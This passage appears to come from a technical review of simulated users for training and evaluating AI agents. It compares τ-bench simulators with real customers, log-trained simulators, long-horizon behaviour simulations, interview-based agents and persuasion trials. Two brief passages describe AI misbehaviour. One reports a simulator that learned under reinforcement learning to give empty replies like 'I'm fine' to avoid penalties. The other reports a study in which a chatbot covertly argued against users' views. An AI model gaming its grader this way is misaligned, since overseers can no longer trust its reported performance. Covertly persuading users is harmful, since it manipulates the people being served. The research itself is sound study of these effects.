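A more capable model wasn't reliably a better simulator. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, less than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at 62.1.

The simulators were too cooperative. In one airline task, the agent pointed out that a reservation wasn't for the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. A human customer whose agent had found the wrong booking just repeated "Wrong reservation".

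The simulated users also gave too much information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent asked a person returning an air purifier for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed only a name and a postcode. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the conversation in three turns, while the person took eight.

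Finally, the simulators rarely pushed back. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous" when the agent wouldn't waive a fee, but simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

All this makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate, up to 77.8%. At that rate, the agent fails about 39% less often than it does with people. This could matter just as much for training, because a developer who drops tasks with a pass rate above 70% would discard some that the agent still often fails with real customers.

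These success rates come from τ-bench's grader, which checks the database. People often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. A simulated customer's opinion isn't a good substitute, because GPT-5.1, as the customer, overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale.

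The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a role, so none stood to lose $38. The count of reactions to errors relies on word lists and covers every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations where the participant hadn't played the role properly. In a check, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations, and it may have removed some of the least cooperative customers.

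Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by prompting it, on 50 of the tasks, to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so better prompts may exist.

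### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents' scores could therefore differ by 9 points just because their developers used different simulators.

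For the human study, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

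Some of the first difference is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the "impossible" group may well have included tasks that were merely hard. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between groups of people in the same way, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation (points) |
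|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted its results with them less accurately. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 33.4% of the time with these speakers and 52.1% of the time with the other American group, though the first figure comes from only 22 people. The differences in success rate between countries weren't statistically significant.

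The error depends on both the task and the customer, so the shop couldn't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points. An agent could improve in simulation while getting worse for a group of customers that the simulator doesn't resemble.

### Training a simulator on what users wrote

A chat model has learned to be helpful, clear and patient, so it is poorly suited to playing an annoyed customer. Developers can instead take a logged conversation up to one of the assistant's replies and train a model to predict the user's next message. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes this as a standard approach, in which the model also receives a short statement of what the user wants. A model trained on the shop's log would learn what customers typed after the agent asked for an order number.

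UserLM, which Naous and colleagues released in 2025, learned from the user side of WildChat in this way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) summarises the original finding that assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users than with cooperative ones. HumanLM's developers argued that a model can copy a user's phrasing and still miss the state of mind behind it, so they rewarded their model for describing states that fit what the real user wrote. They reported that this worked better than plain imitation.

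Yet UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, and HumanLM scored 46.9, the lowest of all 31 simulators. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model given a prompt, scored 69.5, so the two models' small size doesn't explain their low scores.

The tests measure different abilities. UserLM learned to continue open-ended chats from a brief intent, and it does this well. On a large collection of human messages, its perplexity was 8.38, compared with 12.54 for Qwen3-8B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A τ-bench customer has to follow a long instruction and give the right details at the right time. UserLM averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The task may have been even further from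 what HumanLM was trained to do, because the version in the comparison was called HumanLM-opinion.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes population-level from trace-level fidelity. A simulator has population-level fidelity if its conversations, taken together, show the same patterns as people's. It has trace-level fidelity if each conversation keeps to the simulated user's goal, constraints and persona. A model trained only on logs could write like WildChat's users in general but still produce a customer who asks for a replacement when the assigned goal is a refund.

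The disagreement also casts some doubt on the original evidence for UserLM. Agents succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions, not to their realism. An assistant will do badly with a realistically difficult customer, but also with one who gives the wrong order number, so a lower score alone can't show that a simulator is realistic.

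### Simulators since mid-2026

The same researchers then trained their own simulator, Osim-8B (*OdysSim*; Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including WildChat, forum discussions and psychology experiments, followed by reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks. Osim-8B scored 75.4 on the index, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1. Its reactions to errors scored 93.2, close to people's 93.5, but it was less accurate at reproducing how difficult people make the agent's task. The agent's success rates with Osim-8B differed from those with people by 25.5 points on average, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

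The reinforcement learning needed close supervision. When the grader subtracted points for mistakes, the model learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong.

In October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, added two things to this kind of training. One was a set of 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Ordinary logs lack this information. The most common difficult behaviour in these conversations was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. The other was practice at 13 such behaviours in customer-support scenarios, including changing the requirements halfway through and not answering a question. Phan and colleagues had no survey data, so their version of the index leaves out the ratings:

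| Simulator | Five-part index | Average gap in the agent's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.8 | 8.1 |
| Osim-8B | 80.4 | 13.5 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 80.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3 | 20.8 |

Small models trained on human conversations now do better than the leading general models with a prompt, reversing the earlier result. The exact scores depend on the setup. Without the ratings, Osim-8B averages 76.4 in the *OdysSim* paper, four points lower than in this retest.

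The last column is also doubtful. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with the three general models. But the original study reported 63.6% for GPT-5.2, so the people had probably talked to an older agent. Part of the 20-point gap may come from the better agent rather than from simulated customers being easier than real ones. The mismatch would also favour MIMESIS, because a simulator that gives the newer agent the older agent's success rate looks accurate even if the newer agent would have succeeded more often with real customers.

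Other recent work also shows the limits of prompting. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that prompting couldn't close this gap but changing the model's weights did. The simulator's judgements of which results were relevant already agreed well with an official evaluation, so it could be used to grade results even though it didn't write like a real user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes training a model to write replies that a judge can't tell from the real user's. On that test, GPT-5 did little better than the much smaller Qwen3-8B did without this training.

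Some general models simulate users better than others, though. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real and simulated replies at the same points in WildChat conversations. Real users push back more when an assistant challenges their position. One GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less, while another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. The first simulator mainly objected when the assistant was wrong, and it corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. For example, such a model might admit that a shop's limit for returns is 30 days when it was asked to play a customer who believes it is 60. A prompt that limited what the simulator knew helped, but adding examples of real users' replies to the prompt didn't.

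### What human logs change

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of human logs. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, all using Qwen2.5-14B, and kept the judges and training method the same. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users.

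| Simulator | Material in each conversation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A goal summarised from a logged conversation | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | The goal and the user's first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a persona | The goal and a trait such as impatience | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on logs | The goal, after training on users' messages in WildChat | 68.4% |

Opening the simulated conversation with a logged user message helped, but fine-tuning the simulator on users' later messages as well helped more. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of the time against the one trained with the real-opening simulator. Even the simplest simulator took its goals from real conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without human seeds.

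WildBench may favour a simulator trained on WildChat, so Suh and colleagues also had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant. The one trained with plain role-play won 50.6%, so people showed no detectable preference for it, even though its scores with its own simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5. This study didn't include the simulator with real opening messages.

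A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned on logs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the WildBench win rate to 75.0%, while role-play with a persona showed no significant gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing. It was not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer than on understanding the user.

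Refunds have elements of both. The shop can use the kettle message to open a simulated conversation, but it needs the rest of the log to learn how customers answer a request for an order number. It should also set some conversations aside to test the simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend running most comparisons in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the agents rank the same.

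Suh and colleagues limited their simulated conversations to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. A refund request can go on longer, because a customer whose money hasn't arrived may come back three weeks later and expect the shop to remember the request.

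## Simulating people over months and years

Developers want assistants that can help the same person for months. To practise that in simulation, an agent needs a simulated person who changes over those months. For example, three weeks after a shop promises a refund for a kettle, the customer may have changed cards, bought a better kettle elsewhere or forgotten about the money. A simulator that plays the customer for only five exchanges doesn't need to include such changes.

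### What changes between conversations

To simulate a customer in one conversation, a developer can write a fixed goal and profile into the prompt. Over half a year, both are likely to change. Someone furnishing a first flat wants cheap things quickly, but a year later may want fewer and better ones. Habits form and lapse, often without any decision that a log would record. Consequences can arrive late, as when a slow refund loses the shop an order at Christmas. Other people matter too, such as a partner who bought the couple's kettle.

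The assistant also changes how the people it serves behave. A customer who gets one easy refund may start ordering coats in three sizes and returning two. One who is refused may phone instead of using the chat.

A single-session simulator needs only a rule for what a person in a given state types next. A long simulation also needs a rule for how the state changes:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, w_t, a_t)$$

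Here $s_t$ is the person's state on day $t$ (their goals, habits, knowledge and mood), $a_t$ is what the assistant does, and $w_t$ is everything else that happens to them. The shop's log contains all of $a_t$, very little of $w_t$, and only the parts of $s_t$ that the customer mentions.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that elapsed time is also informative. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring a subject. Ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations suggest a higher risk, although the two transcripts could contain much the same words.

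### Why no program can grade the result

A program can check part of a long simulation. For example, if a simulated shop has a calendar, the program can test whether the agent paid a promised refund on day 21 and remembered why. Such tasks have definite right answers, as shorter ones do.

There is no reference solution for whether the customer would still be there on day 21. A language model can judge whether the story is plausible, but it learned what is plausible from the same kind of text as the model that wrote the story. The only real test is to compare the simulation with what people did, and collecting those data takes as long as the behaviour itself. Recruiting more people makes the measurement more precise but doesn't shorten the study. By the end of a year-long study, the developer has probably replaced the assistant that the participants were using.

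Reinforcement learning also compares several attempts at the same task. In a simulation, eight versions of the assistant can each serve the same customer over the same six months. A real customer can go through those months only once, with one version, so there are no other results to compare.

### Small errors over six months

Suppose that 99.0% of the people using the shop's app on one day are still customers the next day, and that a simulator puts the figure at 99.5%. On any one day the two look alike. Out of 1,000 customers, the shop loses about 10 and the simulator about 5, and chance alone would often move the first number by three. If the daily rate $r$ stays constant, the share left after $t$ days is $r^t$:

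| Days | Real customers left (99.0%) | Simulated customers left (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 74% | 86% |
| 90 | 40% | 64% |
| 180 | 16% | 41% |

After 180 days, the simulator has two and a half times as many customers as the real shop. An assistant trained to please these simulated customers would be practising largely on ones whose real counterparts had left.

A month of real data would expose this error but could miss others. Suppose half of the real customers have a 98.5% chance of staying each day and the other half have a 99.5% chance. The average on the first day is 99.0%, so a simulator that gives everyone 99.0% matches it. After 30 days the shop has 74.8% of its customers and the simulator has 74.0%, a gap too small for a modest study to detect. After 180 days the shop has about 24% and the simulator has 16%, because the loyal half makes up more and more of those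 who remain. A simulator that leaves out the differences between people can therefore match the average closely for weeks and then drift away from it.

### Three months of real behaviour

Current simulators seem to remove these differences. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, comes from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. It contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 people from September to November 2025, as they watched videos and live streams, saw advertisements, searched, shopped and wrote to customer service. To choose the 200, a program grouped users by behaviour and took the person nearest the centre of each group. This covers many types of user but favours the typical member of each type.

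Single sessions leave out much of what leads to a purchase. The researchers took 180 purchases and similar events from the logs, had a model trace what had led to each, and checked the results by hand. More than 60% depended on something that had happened over three days earlier, and 82% involved more than one part of the app. In one case, a search for the brand Xiaomi led to a purchase 12 days later, after the user had watched videos and a live stream.

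In each of 6,000 tests, a model received a user's profile, their history and the current situation, and had to predict what the user did. Chen and colleagues tested 11 models. They also asked three people with engineering degrees to make the same predictions on a sample of the tasks, with a search tool for the histories. Higher scores are better:

| What they predicted | People | Claude Opus 4.5 |
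|---|---|---|
| Likes, shares and similar actions on videos | 50.21 | 33.05 |
| How long the user watched | 68.83 | 64.19 |
| Actions during live streams | 46.79 | 31.70 |
| Responses to advertisements | 54.76 | 51.16 |
| Shopping actions | 41.46 | 29.98 |
| Messages to customer service | 74.63 | 57.21 |
| Average | 56.11 | 44.55 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the 11 models, and the others averaged between 32 and 41. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do considerably better. Models could also exceed the human score. The three annotators were strangers to the users, and they made mistakes mainly because they missed evidence buried in the long histories, which a model with good search could find.

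The most informative result on the need for human data comes from a smaller experiment in which Chen and colleagues removed or swapped users' histories. They measured how often Qwen3-235B ranked an occasion when the user acted above one when the user didn't, where guessing gives 0.50. The model scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with only the profile, and 0.49 with somebody else's history. In this setting, even a persona with detailed demographics doesn't substitute for a record of what the person did.

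Extending the history from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens didn't reliably improve performance, though, and summarizing or searching the history gave only modest gains.

The simulated users were also too active and too similar to one another. Real users took a positive action, such as a like or a purchase, on fewer than 10% of occasions, while simulators such as Qwen3-235B overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. To measure individuality, Chen and colleagues divided the typical difference between samples of one person's behaviour by the typical difference between people, so a ratio close to 1 means that one person's behaviour varies almost as much as behaviour across different people. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones.

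A further comparison concerns how interests change. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of subjects a person engages with on two consecutive days, the drift is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a person looks at cooking, football and phones on Monday and cooking, phones and travel on Tuesday, two of the four subjects appear on only one day, which gives a drift of 0.5. Real users averaged 0.63, while the characters in LoCoMo, a dataset of long model-written conversations, averaged 0.17.

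This gap is real but hard to interpret. LoCoMo dates from early 2024, so the models used to generate it are several generations old. Its characters also chat with each other, while Kuaishou's users scroll through a feed, and the platform's recommendations determine much of what they see. Some of the 0.63 therefore comes from changes in the feed rather than in the person. A fair test would use a 2026 model to generate the same kind of log as the real one, covering the same number of days.

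OmniBehavior's scores are also optimistic as a guide to long simulation, because the model is given the user's real behavior up to that point before every prediction. In a simulation that runs by itself, the model would be given its own earlier predictions instead, so an invented purchase would become part of the history used for the next prediction.

### A week in one office

In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the simulation run for one working day at a time. Eleven cameras recorded a shared office for a week, and annotators labelled each person's behavior as one of six activities, such as using a computer, talking or eating. The recording covers 43 hours and 55 people, but only five appeared often enough to simulate.

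The researchers simulated the five people in six ways and compared the results with the recordings. In the simplest version, the model knew only a name and pronouns. Three others added a description the person had written, a description a model had inferred from the recordings, or two full days of the person's real activities. For the last two, a program counted how often one activity followed another for each person and how common each activity was at each time of day, then drew the next activity from those counts. One of these two versions also let the language model propose activities.

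| Measure | Real people | Without statistics (four versions) | Statistics only | Statistics and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in how the day divides among activities | 0 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Changes of activity per day | 26.7 | 11.7 to 15.9 | 64.7 | 59.0 |
| Variation between one person's days | 0.097 | 0.043 to 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

The statistics made the division of the day among activities about twenty times more accurate. But they also made the simulated people switch activities more than twice as often as the real people and repeat nearly the same day.

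Both faults probably follow from the method. A program that uses only the current activity and the time of day can't reserve a particular day for a long meeting. If someone spends every Tuesday afternoon in meetings and every Thursday afternoon at the computer, the program counts the two activities equally and generates a mixture of both on each afternoon, so the weekly totals are right but neither day matches the person's schedule.

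Cheng and colleagues took the statistics from the same days they used for the comparison, to see how well each method reproduces behaviour it has been shown. That favours the statistical versions on the first measure, which makes their failure on the other two more striking. The study covered five people and one office, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

They also found that errors shrank when they averaged over all five people before comparing, because too many coffee breaks for one person cancelled out too few for another. A developer who checks only the population's totals could therefore approve a simulator that gets every individual wrong. The cameras also recorded what people did but not why, so a simulator that matches one week of behavior may fail once something changes, such as the arrival of an AI assistant. Developers usually want to study the effects of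 such a change.

### Keeping a simulated life going

Other researchers start from invented people and try to keep their lives consistent over time. The best-known early example is Generative Agents, a town of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its central finding was that characters lost coherence within hours of simulated time unless they could retrieve their past experiences and periodically reflect on them.

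In November 2026, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *E2Sim*, reported a simulation that lasted 60 days. It has ten characters in four connected settings and begins with a written scenario instead of records of real people. Each character has stable traits, such as a background, a personality and a long-term ambition, and a changing state that includes goals, plans, interests, known facts and an inbox. Every day has six time slots, and each slot runs as follows:

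1. The program delivers any consequences that are now due, such as a trip agreed last week, and may add an outside event, such as the announcement of a concert. Characters update their states, but only with what they could have observed.
2. For each character, one model proposes a goal for work and another a goal for the rest of life. The two exchange arguments, and a selector picks one goal or both.
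3. A model writes several ways the action might turn out, from good to bad, and the program picks one at random.
4. A judge model decides whether the chosen action could happen fully, partly or not at all under the current conditions.
5. After all the characters have acted, the program merges the results into the shared world, sends messages and schedules later consequences.

The third step picks the outcome at random because a model tended to choose success when it picked the outcome itself, even when instructed to consider setbacks. Projects that should take months also finished unrealistically fast.

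Gong and colleagues compared E2Sim with four simpler methods in which a model writes each day's events directly. *Direct* gives the model the whole story so far, *Guided* adds instructions about known errors, *Per-Actor* writes each character separately, and *Summary* replaces older events with a summary. A model then divided the characters' actions into threads, such as a study that goes wrong and has to be repeated, and judged whether each thread was meaningful.

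| Method | Near-duplicate actions | Meaningful threads per 1,000 character-slots | Consistency with a character's past (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2Sim | 22.3% | 21.4 | 52.1 |
| Direct | 73.5% | 3.9 | 56.5 |
| Guided | 62.8% | 10.3 | 52.9 |
| Per-Actor | 60.5% | 8.3 | 54.2 |
| Summary | 71.0% | 6.4 | 47.8 |

E2Sim clearly reduced repetition but didn't make the characters more consistent. Repetition is a serious problem for training data, since most of a 60-day record from the simpler methods would be near-copies. The researchers ran each method only once, and the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, wrote and judged the stories.

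All of these measures test coherence, and Gong and colleagues say they don't test fidelity to real people. In one story, the kettle's owner waits three weeks for the refund, complains once and keeps ordering from the shop. In another, the owner says nothing and never comes back. A judge could give both stories full marks for coherence, but the shop needs to know how many customers follow each path, which these scores don't measure.

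For example, the simulation chooses outcomes uniformly at random from a model's list of good and bad ones. In a 14-day continuation, 49% of the characters' actions did not happen as stated. When Gong and colleagues removed the random choice, the figure fell to 19%. Either rate could be closer to ordinary life, and there is no reason to expect a uniform choice to produce the real one.

Coherence scores can rise when a simulation gets worse. When the researchers stopped the characters from forming new goals, the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5, but 30% of the character-slots in the second week had no active project, compared with 1% in the full system. One character was reduced to taking repeated breaks.

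A seven-day simulation cost $6.83, about ten cents per character per day, compared with $102.69 for an older system called Concordia. At that price, a developer can generate years of simulated experience far faster than anyone can check its accuracy.

### Agents based on interviews

The best evidence that models can imitate particular people comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the surveys, games and experiments two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person is over time.

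In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives one person's material and predicts that person's answers to questions it hasn't seen. These are the results on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
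| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were barely better than guessing the most common answer, much as profiles added little in OmniBehavior. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers. A randomly chosen fifth of the interview still gave 67.1%. A modest amount of human material about the right person therefore improves predictions considerably, at least for attitudes.

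The new version of the study tests the objection by Peng and colleagues that simulated individuals tend to be generic. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the actual person rose to 73%, so the simulations were closer to the person than to the generic simulation. The spread of answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the spread among real people.

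Behaviour was harder to predict. In the economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. In the five experiments, the richer simulations still exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2. A two-hour interview seems to be a good guide to people's survey answers but a much poorer guide to what they do with money.

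The study also covers a short period. Participants filled in the surveys soon after the interviews, and repeated them two weeks later to measure their consistency, not how they had changed. The simulations describe a person at one time, and the study didn't test whether the same interview would predict that person's answers after a year in a new job or a year with an AI assistant.

Centaur comes closer to simulating behaviour. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the next choice of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. But these are mostly short laboratory tasks, and Centaur predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices, as the models in OmniBehavior do.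 *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) found that when Centaur generated whole sequences of choices by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's, so a model that predicts the next choice well can still be unreliable over a long simulation.

These results weaken the claim that models can't simulate individuals at all, but they don't yet show whether models can simulate a person over the months between surveys.

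### Eight weeks with real users

Political persuasion offers a rare chance to compare short tests with a longer one. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found across nearly 19,000 conversations that AI changed minds more effectively in a single conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

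It is tempting to build a long simulation from these pieces. Suppose a chatbot argues with someone once a week, each conversation moves their opinion by one unit, and 40% of the movement remains after four weeks. The share that survives each week is then $0.4^{1/4} \approx 0.80$, and straight after the eighth conversation the total is

$$1 + 0.80 + 0.80^2 + \dots + 0.80^7 \approx 4$$

This crude model predicts that eight weeks of persuasion have about four times the effect of one conversation.

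In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in an eight-week experiment. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

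The comparison isn't exact, since the chatbot in the toy model brings up the subject every week and the real one discussed it only when it came up. But that difference is where a simulation would most easily have gone wrong. To predict the result, a developer would have needed to know how often people mention economic policy to a chatbot in everyday use, how they respond when it disagrees in passing, and how much of the effect fades before the next mention. A test that assigns people to a persuasive conversation removes the first of these questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla similarly conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

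A week before these results came out, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies weren't visible in the world. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a warning about other tasks that are hard to check, because it is one of the few where test results can be compared with real-world evidence. The absence of visible effects was weak evidence by itself, since a small shift in opinion across a country is hard to trace to chatbots, but the experiment strengthens the argument.

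The study doesn't show that long use of AI leaves people unchanged. Eight weeks is short, the study concerned one policy, and dependence on a chatbot might develop quite differently from a change in political opinion.

### The records a long simulation would need

A simulator needs dated, repeated records of the same people to learn how they change. A million conversations from a million different people contain plenty about how people write but almost nothing about what any one of them does the next month. The records also have to include what the assistant did, what happened afterwards, and who left. Departures are easy to miss because people who leave stop producing data. If the shop trains a simulator only on customers with six months of history, the simulator will learn only from the 16% who stayed.

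Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to get such records. Controlled trials can show what the assistant caused, because they assign people to different versions at random. However, the trials listed in the paper lasted only three to twelve weeks, participants drop out, and people who know researchers will read their chats may behave differently. Field studies of ordinary use are more natural and can run for longer, but they can't easily separate the assistant's effect from everything else in a person's life, and companies own most of the data. Simulations are cheap and expose nobody to harm, but they tend to become unrealistic as they get longer, and they can't reveal risks that are missing from the model's training data. A developer would sensibly combine all three, using a trial to establish the main effects, logs to show how common each situation is, and a simulation to fill the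 gaps between them.

Consent limits which long-term records are available for simulating people. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user hasn't agreed to training, so a six-month record can exist only for people who agreed, and they may differ from those who didn't. A person's record also mentions partners, colleagues and children who never consented. In the office study, Cheng and colleagues put up signs, sent messages and offered to delete anyone's data, but they acknowledge that visitors were less able to opt out than regular occupants.

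Long histories are harder to anonymize than single messages. A program can mask the name and address in the kettle message, but a sequence of 180 days may identify a person by its pattern alone. Formal privacy also requires more random noise. With the kind of noise that Ma and Rajtmajer used for private seeds, protecting 180 records from one person takes about $\sqrt{180} \approx 13$ times as much noise as protecting a single record with the same guarantee.

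The usual precautions also make the records less useful. Cheng and colleagues released activity labels and positions without the video or calendar dates. This protects the people in the office, but without the dates, users of the data can't tell how much time passed between recorded days. Chen and colleagues deleted interactions that a model had flagged as harmful, including hate speech, so the public data probably contain less hostility than the platform does, even though a lack of hostility is one of the main faults they found in simulators.

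Shorter measurements can still rule out a simulator, because one that gets a single week wrong, as the one that produced repetitive office workers did, shouldn't be trusted over a year. They can also compare two assistants over the weeks that people actually used them. Simulated months are a reasonable way to train memory and bookkeeping, such as tracking a promised refund, because a program can check those.

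They are much weaker as forecasts. A one-month result can substitute for a one-year result only if the assistant's effect on the later months comes entirely through what the first month's result already captures. An assistant that approves every refund would probably raise satisfaction in the first month. If it also teaches customers to claim refunds they aren't owed, the cost appears later and isn't visible in the first month's survey.

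The shop could test its simulator by recording its predictions about real customers and checking them four months later. It would randomly assign willing customers to one of two assistants, give the simulator data from their first eight weeks, and have it forecast who will order, complain or leave in each of the following four months.
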